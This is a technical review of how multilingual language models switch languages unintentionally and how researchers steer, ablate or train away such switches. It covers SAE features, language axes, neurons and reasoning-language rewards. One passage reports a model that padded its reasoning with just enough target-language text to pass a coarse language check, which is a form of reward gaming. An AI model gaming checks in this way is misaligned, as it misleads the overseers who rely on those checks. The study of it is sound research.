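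In all five models, the average pre-activation of the Chinese feature rose before that token. Such a rise, for instance from −2 to −0.5, could be invisible in the activations alone.

The model computes the first Chinese token from the residual stream at the last position before the switch, so a high value there may reflect little more than the choice of Chinese itself, rather than an early sign of it. A rise at earlier positions is more interesting because it suggests that a switch can build up over several tokens. However, a smooth average does not prove that the build-up is smooth in each answer, since sudden jumps at slightly different positions would average out to the same curve.

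To test whether the feature helps cause the switch, Deng and colleagues changed the stream $x$ at the last layer, at the position just before the Chinese token:

$$x' = x - \lambda d$$

Here $d$ is the direction of the feature and $\lambda$ sets how much of it they remove. They call this ablation, though subtracting a fixed amount is the same as steering with a negative strength. The larger $\lambda$ was, the fewer answers switched to Chinese. Pushing the stream far enough in any direction might change the next token, so the English feature is an important control. Subtracting it in the same way had little effect, which means the switches depended on the Chinese direction in particular.

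The subtraction had to be large to work well. Deng and colleagues believe this is because earlier layers also contain Chinese features, which a change at the last layer doesn't affect. But large changes, or changes at many layers, can damage the model's other abilities. They therefore decided to train the model to keep the features' activations low on its own.

### Training the intruding feature down

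Their method, sparse autoencoder-guided supervised finetuning (SASFT), adds a penalty to ordinary training on example answers. To prevent switches to a language $L$, the penalty looks at training text in every other language $j$ and adds up how far the features of $L$ rise above their usual level:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_{j \neq L}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_j}\left[\sum_{s \in S_L} \text{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - \alpha_j\big)\right]$$

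In this formula, $D_j$ is the set of residual streams for text in language $j$, $S_L$ is the set of features of $L$, and $f_s(x)$ is a feature's pre-activation. The threshold $\alpha_j$ is the feature's average pre-activation on text in language $j$, estimated before training. The function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature below its threshold costs nothing. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}}$$

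where the first term rewards predicting the example answers and $\lambda$, now a different constant, sets the weight of the penalty.

If the Chinese feature has an average pre-activation of −2 on Thai text, a value of −3 incurs no penalty and a value of −0.5 incurs a penalty of 1.5. With a threshold of zero, −0.5 would also incur no penalty. Deng and colleagues tested a zero threshold too, and it was usually less effective. In one case, it raised the rate of switches to Russian in Gemma 2 2B from 0.57 to 0.90 percent, while estimated thresholds lowered the rate to 0.22 percent.

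For the main experiment, they trained the base versions of five models on up to 210,000 examples, most of them in English and the language to be suppressed. The penalty covered two features in each of the last two layers. They then asked for answers in three other languages, eight times per prompt, and counted an answer as an error if it contained even one character in the script of the suppressed language. The rates below compare ordinary training with SASFT on the larger datasets:

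| Model | Switches to Chinese | Switches to Russian | Switches to Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74% → 0.42% | 0.57% → 0.22% | 3.45% → 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78% → 0.41% | 0.12% → 0.01% | 0.81% → 0.13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16% → 0.28% | 0.67% → 0.28% | 0.57% → 0.46% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81% → 0.22% | 0.19% → 0.03% | 0.36% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96% → 0.66% | 0.16% → 0.07% | 0.43% → 0.07% |

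Including the smaller datasets, the rate fell in all 30 comparisons, and by more than half in 23 of them, so the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. But some of the largest percentage drops are based on few errors. The Russian result for Gemma 2 9B was a drop from about 33 to about 3 answers out of 27,568.

Comparing SASFT with two other methods helps show why it works. One method used reinforcement learning to reward the model for keeping to the right language throughout an answer. SASFT had a lower error rate in 28 of the 30 comparisons. The other method penalised the probabilities of all tokens in the unwanted language. It has the same aim as SASFT but acts on the output instead of the features, and it was less effective in every comparison. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the rate of switches to Russian only from 0.12 to 0.11 percent. This suggests that language features are more than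 a by-product of the model's choice of words, because otherwise there would be little reason for training on them to work better than training on the words themselves.

Other tests showed no general loss of ability. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.13 points on a multilingual knowledge test and 4.14 on a programming test. Qwen3 8B lost 2.06 points on the knowledge test but gained 2.40 on the programming test.

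When Deng and colleagues applied the penalty to a single layer, it was generally less effective the further that layer was from the output. Penalising several of the last layers together gave better and more stable results. Combining several features also worked better than using one, as expected if many components carry the language.

### Suppressing the intruder or strengthening the intended language

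SASFT could also work the other way round, by keeping the features of the intended language high. Deng and colleagues tested this with a loss that penalises the features of language $M$ when they fall below their average $\beta_M$ on text in $M$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enhance}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_M}\left[\sum_{s \in S_M} \text{ReLU}\big(\beta_M - f_s(x)\big)\right]$$

They tried it on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B with Arabic and Thai as the intended languages. For Arabic prompts, the rates of switching were as follows:

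| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary training | Strengthening Arabic | Suppressing the unwanted language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Chinese | 1.14% | 1.31% | 0.61% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Russian | 1.22% | 0.70% | 0.26% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Chinese | 1.04% | 0.26% | 0.17% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Russian | 0.26% | 0.17% | 0.00% |

Suppression did better in ten of the twelve combinations of model, intended language and unwanted language, and tied at zero in the other two. The individual differences are tiny. There were only 1,146 Arabic prompts, and the rates suggest that the team ran each one once in this experiment, so 0.09 percent is a single answer. The totals across all twelve combinations are firmer, with about 64 faulty answers after ordinary training, 45 after strengthening and 18 after suppression.

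The paper does not explain the difference, and neither does the way a model turns scores into probabilities. Raising the scores of all Arabic tokens by some amount changes their odds against Chinese tokens exactly as much as lowering the scores of all Chinese tokens by the same amount.

A more likely reason is that the features of two languages can be high at the same time, so raising the Arabic feature need not lower the Chinese one. Arabic features may also dip for harmless reasons, such as a number or a foreign name, and part of the strengthening loss's effect goes into correcting those dips. A rise of the Chinese feature in Arabic text is much more closely tied to the error.

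On this explanation, a stray Chinese word appears in Arabic text because the Chinese feature becomes too active, while the representation of Arabic may be normal. Measuring the Arabic feature in the tokens before a switch would test this. If it falls as the Chinese feature rises, a weak representation of Arabic is also part of the cause.

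## Testing causes by steering and removing a language direction

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of ways to steer a model's language, reports that a linear classifier can identify a text's language from Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream with over 99 percent accuracy from layer 14 of 32 onward. It also shows that such a signal may have little influence on the output. The researchers asked the model 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages and tried to steer all the answers into one target language at a time. When they shifted the residual stream along the classifier's direction for Greek, 4.8 percent of the answers were in Greek, barely more than the 3.1 percent of questions that were in Greek.

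### Why a readable signal may go unused

A classifier can exploit any reliable difference between languages, even one too small to affect the later layers. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard way of building classifiers, makes this easy to see. Its direction is

$$v = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{other}})$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average streams for the target language and for other languages, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the stream varies within a language. If the components of the stream vary independently, the weight of each is the difference between its averages divided by its variance. Here is an invented example with two components:

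| Component | Difference between the languages | Standard deviation within a language | Weight in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 / 25 = 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 1 / 0.04 = 25 |

The languages differ mostly in A, but the classifier relies almost entirely on B, where the difference is small but dependable. If the later layers respond to A, pushing the stream along the classifier's direction will hardly change the language. In *CLaS-Bench*, the plain difference between the averages did steer Llama much better than LDA or a trained probe. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that the trained classifiers overfit their data, which may also partly explain the result.

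Estimates of how much a component contributes to the next token can also mislead. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed the activations of a few units in Gemma 2 2B and varied the prompt to see whether the output stayed the same. In a sentiment task, fixing the five units with the highest estimated contributions preserved the output 41 percent of the time. Fixing units found by a search for those sufficient to preserve it worked 92 percent of the time, with an average of 1.5 units. When the team tried to force Chinese output, fixing the top five contributors often left the text in its original language or made it incoherent.

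### Computing and testing a language axis

Srivastav tested whether a single direction can control the output language in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters: three Qwen 3.5 models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 12B and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. The experiments switched all seven models between English and Chinese, and also switched the two smallest between Spanish and each of those languages.

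To find the axis for a language pair, Srivastav ran 10,000 or 20,000 pairs of translated United Nations sentences through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each sentence. The next steps were to subtract the overall average $\mu_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Of the 150 leading directions, Srivastav kept the one that best separated the two languages relative to the spread within each. This unit vector $d_\ell$ is the language axis, and the position of a stream $h$ along it is

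$$z = (h - \mu_\ell) \cdot d_\ell$$

Steering moves the stream along the axis:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta_\ell\, d_\ell$$

Here $\Delta_\ell$ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis, so $\alpha = 1$ moves the stream about as far as translating a typical sentence would. Ablation sets the position on the axis to zero and leaves everything else unchanged:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu_\ell) \cdot d_\ell\big)\, d_\ell$$

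*CLaS-Bench* also tested a PCA-based method, which came last. But that method computed its components from text in the target language alone, so they captured how sentences in that language differ from one another. Srivastav's axis comes from text in both languages and captures the difference between the two languages.

Adding any large enough vector might disturb the model and change its language. To test this, Srivastav added random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, steering from English to Chinese with $\alpha = 5$ produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector. Steering from Chinese to English lowered the share of Chinese characters from its normal 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random vector lowered it only to 86.6%. The effect in this model therefore depended on the vector's direction.

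All four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters also switched completely in both directions at some combination of layer and steering strength. Srivastav tested only selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, where steering was strong towards English and weaker towards Chinese.

These experiments give little evidence about whether a model selects a language and maintains it by the same mechanism. In the main tests, the steering acted on the last token of the prompt and on every token of the answer, and answers were at most 40 tokens long. Researchers could separate the two by steering only at the end of the prompt and checking whether a long answer stays in the new language.

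### What happens when the axis is gone

Ablation had almost no effect in the early and middle layers of Qwen 3.5 2B. The model kept writing Chinese, with a ratio close to 0.890. At layer 24, the last one, ablation lowered the ratio to 0.176, and the model wrote mostly English. A plausible reason is that after ablation at an earlier layer, later layers can restore the language from other directions or from earlier tokens, but no layer follows the last one. Srivastav interprets the result as a fallback to English and does not conclude that the model needs this axis to represent language.

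The ablation formula supports this caution. The calibration data contained equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, so the average $\mu_\ell$ lies halfway between the two languages, and a typical Chinese stream is half of $\Delta_\ell$ away from it. Setting that stream's position to zero therefore moves it as far towards English as steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ would. The ablated stream may sit at a midpoint that the model treats as English, rather than lack a language.

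Other evidence suggests that English has a special status. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for SAE features that were active on all 100 sentences in a language, unless they were also active on all 100 sequences of random tokens. This filter removed features for punctuation and other general properties of text, and usually left fewer than five per language. Ablating the top two Portuguese features in Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at predicting Portuguese but hardly affected other languages, and ablating the German features did the same for German. Ablating the English features changed almost nothing in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many features.

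Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Language Arithmetics* when they looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are active mainly in one or two languages. At their loosest threshold, they found 2,286 neurons for Chinese and only 151 for English. They then switched off the neurons for one major language after another and asked the model questions in English. With the English neurons off, the model gave a few answers in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons off too, the answers that weren't in English were mainly in Russian. Some answers stayed in English throughout.

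These models may write English when no other language has a strong signal. That would explain why there are so few features and neurons for English and why removing them has so little effect. However, the answers in Spanish and Russian show that English also has some signal. The models may also still answer in English after the removal only because the method missed many of the neurons that matter.

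### The easier path towards English

If English is the default, steering towards it should work under a wider range of conditions than steering away from it. Srivastav compared the two by counting how many outputs across all the tested layers and strengths reached a target-language score of at least 0.8 without heavy repetition:

| Model and other language | Away from English | Towards English |
|---|---|---|
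| Qwen 3.5 2B, Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Chinese | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

Steering towards English was easier in all eight settings. Steering between Chinese and Spanish worked in both directions, but neither direction was consistently easier across the two models. The asymmetry therefore seems specific to English.

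The size of the gap is less certain. For Chinese, the score depends only on the share of Chinese characters, so any text without them counts as a success for English, even if it is in a third language or is fluent-looking nonsense. The Spanish comparison avoids this problem by using a language classifier, but it covers only two small models. Random vectors also pushed some of the larger Qwen models substantially towards English. Part of the very large gap for Qwen 3.5 9B may therefore come from a general tendency to drift into English when disturbed, which fits the idea of a default but is weaker evidence about the axis itself.

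The asymmetry also concerns how many settings work, not how well the best one works. At the layer and strength that *CLaS-Bench* chose for Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the difference between averages produced English in 96.3 percent of answers, Chinese in 99.4 percent and Korean in 99.5 percent. Rates were low for languages with little training data, such as Maltese (8.7 percent) and Tibetan (4.5 percent).

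### Judging whether steering has succeeded

An answer in the target language can still be useless. Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5 2B 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, and tried to make it reason in Chinese:

| Share of the 200 answers | No intervention | Prompt only | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning contains Chinese | 0% | 70.5% | 98% | 100% |
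| Validly formatted | 100% | 99% | 87% | 0% |
| Correct | 92% | 85.5% | 80.5% | 0% |

A test that checked only the language would rank strong steering first, although strong steering never produced a usable answer. Moderate steering lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, but much of this loss came from formatting failures. The model gave a valid final answer to 174 of the 200 questions and got 161 of those right, or 92.5 percent, which is about the same as without steering. This figure may be too favourable, since the 26 questions without a valid answer could have been harder. If the model had answered all 26 correctly, its overall accuracy would have been 93.5 percent, so the loss due to worse reasoning is between zero and 11.5 points.

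Prompting was five points more accurate than moderate steering (not a statistically significant difference), but prompting produced reasoning in Chinese much less often. The better method depends on whether a user cares more about the language or about a parseable answer.

Steering can also change the factual claims in a model's output. In one example, the prompt was a Chinese news sentence about the Nobel committee giving up on reaching Bob Dylan. Without steering, Qwen's Chinese output disputed part of the story but confirmed that Dylan had won the 2016 prize in literature. With steering at layer 18 and $\alpha = 2$, the output stated in fluent English that Dylan had never received the prize. Judged by language alone, this setting was among the most successful in Srivastav's tests, where it lowered the share of Chinese characters to 0.003.

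Srivastav therefore had a language model compare unlabeled steered and unsteered answers. When Qwen 3.5 2B was steered from Chinese to English in one of the best regions, 13 of 18 answers kept the facts and two contradicted them. The sample is tiny and includes only answers that had already passed the tests for language and repetition.

Strong steering in late layers often made models repeat themselves. Srivastav tested 20 combinations of model and steering direction across all layers, and all 20 broke down in some way, typically starting about three quarters of the way through the network. The last layer was unusually fragile in 12 of them.

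Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, ran into the same problem when they steered only the last two layers. They took English talks, translated the second half of each excerpt into another language, and tried to make Llama 3.2 1B continue in English. Their rule multiplies the stream's position on the axis by $1 + s$:

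$$h' = h + s\,\big((h - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

Setting $s = -1$ is the same as ablation. The best values for Llama were between $-3.5$ and $-5$, so removing the language component was not enough. At $-5$, the stream is four times as far from the average as before, on the opposite side. A code-switching index fell from 0.64 to 0.03 for Chinese and from 0.81 to 0.01 for Hindi.

Ordinary English continuations had an index of 0.02, so some of the steered text scored as less mixed than normal English. Goncharov and colleagues warn that strong steering can produce repetition, and a repeated phrase contains no code-switching. Small changes in $s$ could turn fluent mixed text into such repetition.

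### Features, neurons and prompts compared

*CLaS-Bench* measures both the share of answers in the target language and their relevance to the question, as judged by Qwen3-8B, so that irrelevant answers in the right language do not score well. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, averaged over the 32 languages. The instructions were short requests such as "Respond in German", written either in English or in the target language.

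| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average streams | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Language neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Probe direction | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| SAE features | 42.3 | Not tested |
| LDA direction | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| PCA within the target language | 15.1 | 7.1 |

Steering with neurons works about as well as steering with average streams, but how the neurons are changed matters more. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the neurons of the question's language and raised those of the target language. When they added each target neuron's typical activation to its current value, 55.4 percent of answers were in the target language, compared with 42.8 percent when they replaced the current value with the typical one. Adding probably preserves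 more of what the neurons represent about the content.

SAE features did poorly here, but a single one worked well for Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*. Raising one feature at one layer of Gemma 2 9B produced Chinese output for 97.8 percent of English prompts, Japanese for 93.8 percent, Spanish for 88.8 percent and French for 85.2 percent. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team reported the best of three candidate features at each layer.

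The choice of features seems to explain much of the disagreement. Wong and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B using a public set of SAEs and scored the results by multiplying the share of outputs in the right language by a measure of translation quality. Steering with the average difference across all SAE features scored 4.7, while steering with only the few features that passed their random-token filter scored 23.4. The SAEs evidently contained usable language features, but including all the other features weakened their effect.

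The SAE's training data also affects steering. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained two sets of SAEs in the same way, one on English Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia in 21 languages. The multilingual set steered Gemma 2 9B better on every reported measure of language and quality. The gains were smaller for Llama 3.1 8B.

Whether steering beats prompting depends on how well the model follows the prompt. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, did better with a simple prompt than with any kind of steering. In Srivastav's tests on Qwen 3.5 2B, prompting produced Chinese in 83 percent of cases, steering in 90 percent, and both together in 95 percent.

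Whether prompting or steering works better also depends on the task. In Wong and colleagues' tests of single-sentence translation, prompting scored 30.8 on average and their steering method scored 21.8. When the models had to read a long English passage and answer a question about it in another language, prompting scored only 10.8, because the answers were almost always in English, and their method scored 19.4. Chou and colleagues' results suggest that prompting preserves meaning better than steering when it produces the right language. They scored how similar the output was in meaning to the prompt, counting outputs in the wrong language as zero. If that rule applied to both methods, the outputs that were correctly in Chinese had an average similarity of about 0.78 with prompting and 0.52 with steering. Chou and colleagues prompted an instruction-tuned model but steered the base model, so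 the difference between the models may account for some of this gap.

### Why studies disagree about the best layer

Even studies of the same model recommend different layers. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, Chou and colleagues got the best results in layers 29 to 36, while *Multilingual Steering by Design* recommends layers 14 and 23. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same paper recommends layers 13 to 15, but *CLaS-Bench* steered at layer 20, and Gurgurov and colleagues found most language neurons in layers 17 to 28. They note that earlier studies of older models found language neurons in both early and late layers.

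Counting neurons shows where the network represents a language most distinctly, while steering shows where a change has the desired effect on the output. These can be different layers, because a change made at layer 5 is still in the residual stream when it reaches the late layers that turn it into words. Successful steering at an early layer is therefore not evidence that the model chooses its language there.

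Chou and colleagues observed this carrying-over directly. Steering improved sharply at layers 23 and 29 of Gemma 2 9B, and in each of these layers one attention head contributed far more than the others to the language feature. In layers 30 to 33, most of the feature's strength came from what layer 29 had added. So a range of layers can work well for steering because of what the layer just before it contributed.

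Steering strength also changes the ranking. In *CLaS-Bench*, a steering vector of length 1 was enough in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A vector of length 5 made the output incoherent there but worked best around layer 20, probably because the residual stream tends to grow longer as layers add to it, so a vector of fixed length changes it less in later layers. Srivastav instead measures strength in units of the distance between the languages, so $\alpha = 5$ is a different strength in the two studies.

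The best layer to steer also depends on the languages and the direction of the switch. In Qwen 3.5 2B, Srivastav found that steering from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23. Steering from English to Spanish worked well in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, and steering from Spanish to English worked best in the middle layers.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* offers a rule for predicting good layers without trying them all. The idea is that steering needs both a structure that the languages share, so that the output stays fluent, and a clear difference between them. For $N$ languages, the researchers take each language's average difference from the rest at a given layer, compute how strongly these $N$ vectors correlate with one another, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the resulting matrix. The shared part and the separable part are

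$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j} \qquad s = 1 - f$$

If all the vectors were perfectly correlated, $f$ would be 1 and the vectors would not distinguish any language from another. If 21 languages were completely uncorrelated, $f$ would be 1/21, or about 0.05. The rule picks layers where the two parts are equal, which means $f$ is 0.5.

The layers the rule picked gave the best overall balance between language and quality when the prompt asked for one language and the steering pushed towards another. When both pointed to the same language, steering kept improving towards the last layers in Llama 3.1 8B but worked better in early layers in Gemma 2 9B. Reinforcing a language that the prompt already favours apparently works differently from overriding it. The evidence for the rule comes from two models, and the paper describes the 0.5 threshold as a working definition that may not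 apply to other models.

### Reconciling the pull towards English with mixed prompts

Srivastav found that steering towards English was easier, whereas models in *OLA* often answered in Korean because an English question contained a few Korean nouns. These results seem to conflict, but they concern different stages. *OLA* tests how a model infers what the user wants from a prompt. Srivastav changes the stream directly, so the result depends on how the rest of the network responds.

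Both results would follow if models defaulted to English when nothing signalled another language. Korean nouns in a prompt would provide such a signal, so the model answers in Korean. Steering towards English, ablation and, in some models, random noise would all weaken the other language's signal, so the model returns to English.

*CLaS-Bench* comes closest to showing both tendencies in one model. When a question ended with "Respond in English", Llama 3.1 8B answered in English only 3.7 percent of the time. Since 3.1 percent of the questions were already in English, the request had almost no effect on the rest. With steering, the same model answered in English 96.3 percent of the time. The prompt led the model to answer in the question's language, but the model could still write English once steering changed its residual stream.

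This is still only indirect support. The prompts named the language, unlike *OLA*'s, so the model failed to follow an instruction rather than to infer an unstated wish. The failure was also not general. Aya Expanse complied with the same request 89.1 percent of the time, and Qwen 3.5 2B always complied in Srivastav's tests from Chinese. *OLA* and Srivastav also used different models and mostly different languages.

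A direct test would be to steer a model while it answers *OLA*'s mixed questions. If English is the default, weak steering towards English at the end of the prompt should correct most of the Korean answers to English questions, and turning correct English answers into Korean ones should take stronger steering. If both changes needed equally strong steering, the two biases would probably have separate causes.

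## Judging whether a language switch during reasoning is an error

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Many users never read it, so a foreign word there is less clearly an error than one in the answer. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen. While working in Chinese, the model wrote the single word "undefined" in English to describe a division by zero. Although a proofreader would probably correct it, the English word was arguably the most precise one available, because one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another can mean "not yet defined".

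### How a reward for correct answers can produce switching

The first well-known case of language switching during reasoning was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers trained it from a base model using only reinforcement learning. They rewarded correct final answers and a fixed format but did not constrain the reasoning itself. During training, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, which the developers attribute to the large amounts of both languages in the base model's training data.

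The training method samples a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case, and compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely, including any foreign words in it. Suppose eight of the 16 answers mix languages. Six of the mixed answers are correct, compared with two of the other eight. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, correct answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The advantage then averages +0.5 for the mixed answers and −0.5 for the others, so training makes mixing more likely.

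The calculation is the same whether language mixing helped or only occurred alongside something else that did. For example, longer answers give a model more chances both to switch languages and to catch a mistake. If mixing is unrelated to correctness, the reward does not discourage it, so it can also spread by chance.

The language a model reasons in can also become linked to its other behaviour. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), training on about 2,000 examples was enough to make a model follow one policy when it reasoned in English and another when it reasoned in Chinese. Rewarding one of the policies could then change the reasoning language, even if the reward doesn't measure language.

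### Rewarding the model for staying in one language

When the developers trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, they added a reward for language consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

They report that rewarding language consistency slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning more readable. In their test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, consistency declined steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics results were about the same and programming results were slightly worse. Li and colleagues cite the lower performance as a sign that mixing languages helps reasoning, but the nearly unchanged mathematics results give that interpretation little support.

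The developers add this reward to the one for accuracy, so a model can give up some of one to gain more of the other. If a correct answer is worth 1, writing 5 percent of the words in another language lowers the total reward by 0.05. Mixing still increases the expected total if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. Nature Asia (2025) lists occasional language mixing among the finished model's limitations and adds that the developers had optimised it only for Chinese and English.

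Later reward designs leave less room for such a trade. In *R3S* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 only if both the reasoning and the answer are in the target language and the output passes checks for format and repetition. A wrong answer that meets these conditions earns 0.1. Everything else earns nothing, including a correct solution in the wrong language. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives a response to an English prompt the lowest score in the batch minus 10 if its reasoning or answer contains any non-English tokens.

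A strict rule still depends on how it detects the language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined models trained with two rewards. One checked only whether the response as a whole counted as the target language, and the other, from a stronger model acting as judge, favoured good reasoning. One of the resulting models often reasoned with Chinese and English words and inserted just enough of the target language to pass the check. DeepSeek's proportional reward would have detected at least some of the Chinese and English words.

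Models can be trained to reason in a consistent language with little loss of accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewarding only accuracy reduced a small model's language consistency to zero, and adding a consistency term restored it without lowering accuracy. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplied the reward by a term for the language and script of the reasoning. The larger model then reasoned in Cantonese, and its benchmark average was within 1.20 points of that of an earlier version that didn't. Penalizing language features, as SASFT does, is an alternative to rewarding consistency, and in most cases it reduced unwanted switches further.

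### English–Chinese mixing and its effect on accuracy

Li and colleagues looked for the training stage that triggers mixing. They gave models at different stages the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500 in Chinese and English and counted the problems on which each model switched languages, ignoring formulas. With English prompts, every model except DeepSeek-V3-Base switched on fewer than 1 percent of problems. With Chinese prompts, switching was much more common:

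| Model | Main training so far | Chinese problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example answers and human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Example answers and human preferences | 8.4% |
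| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, with a consistency reward and example answers | 27.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on checkable answers triggers language mixing. The results for the Qwen models fit this conclusion better than those for the DeepSeek models. R1-Zero, which was trained without a language-consistency reward, mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, which was trained with one. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because they always had the models output the most probable token. They also discount the high rate of mixing in DeepSeek-V3-Base, since that model often rambled. The models differ in more than one stage of training, and Li and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary.

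To test whether mixing languages improves reasoning, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500. On Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy. They think the model is better at the Gaokao Cloze questions in Chinese but switches to English anyway.

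The loss on MATH500 may overstate the value of mixing. QwQ-32B-Preview often used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Blocking these forces the model to use wording it rarely produces, which could lower accuracy even if Chinese were equally good for reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may do harm. If the whole loss does reflect the value of mixing, though, a consistency reward like DeepSeek's would hardly have stopped it. Only 4.28 percent of the model's tokens were not in Chinese, so mixing would have lowered consistency by about 0.043 and raised accuracy by 0.056.

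Training a model to reason in each style avoids the problem with blocking. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained two models on Korean questions with reasoning in English, in Korean or in a deliberate mixture. In the mixture, the reasoning was mostly in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. The tests covered Korean language and culture, competition mathematics, and professional and academic knowledge:

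| Model and test | English | Korean | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, language and culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, knowledge | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana 1.5 8B, language and culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana 1.5 8B, mathematics | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana 1.5 8B, knowledge | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

The mixture scored highest in five of the six comparisons, though each score comes from a single run and the advantage on the knowledge test was under one point. Mixing can evidently be useful when someone designs it, but it is less clear whether a model finds a useful mixture by itself. *x1* (2026) compared a model with the one it was built on and found slightly larger net gains on problems where mixing had increased than where it had decreased (0.85 against 0.11 percent on a set of competition problems). This is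 only a correlation, which harder or longer solutions could also produce.

### Deliberate strategy or by-product

Li and colleagues call language mixing "a deliberate strategy". If it were, the model should switch mainly where switching helps. To test this, they had QwQ-32B-Preview finish the same solution with and without a switch at a given token. The model made some of these switches itself, and the researchers forced others at points where both languages were likely. They counted a switch as beneficial if only the version with it reached the correct answer, and as harmful if only the version without it did.

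Most switches had no effect on whether the answer was correct. This was true of 7,123 of 8,787 switches on MATH500 and 2,020 of 2,670 on Gaokao Cloze, where 382 helped and 268 harmed. Even these effects may have little to do with language, because changing any token in a long solution can change the steps that follow. Replacing a word with a synonym in the same language would show how often that happens, but the paper reports no such control. Li and colleagues also note that the model sometimes changed language entirely when it was stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

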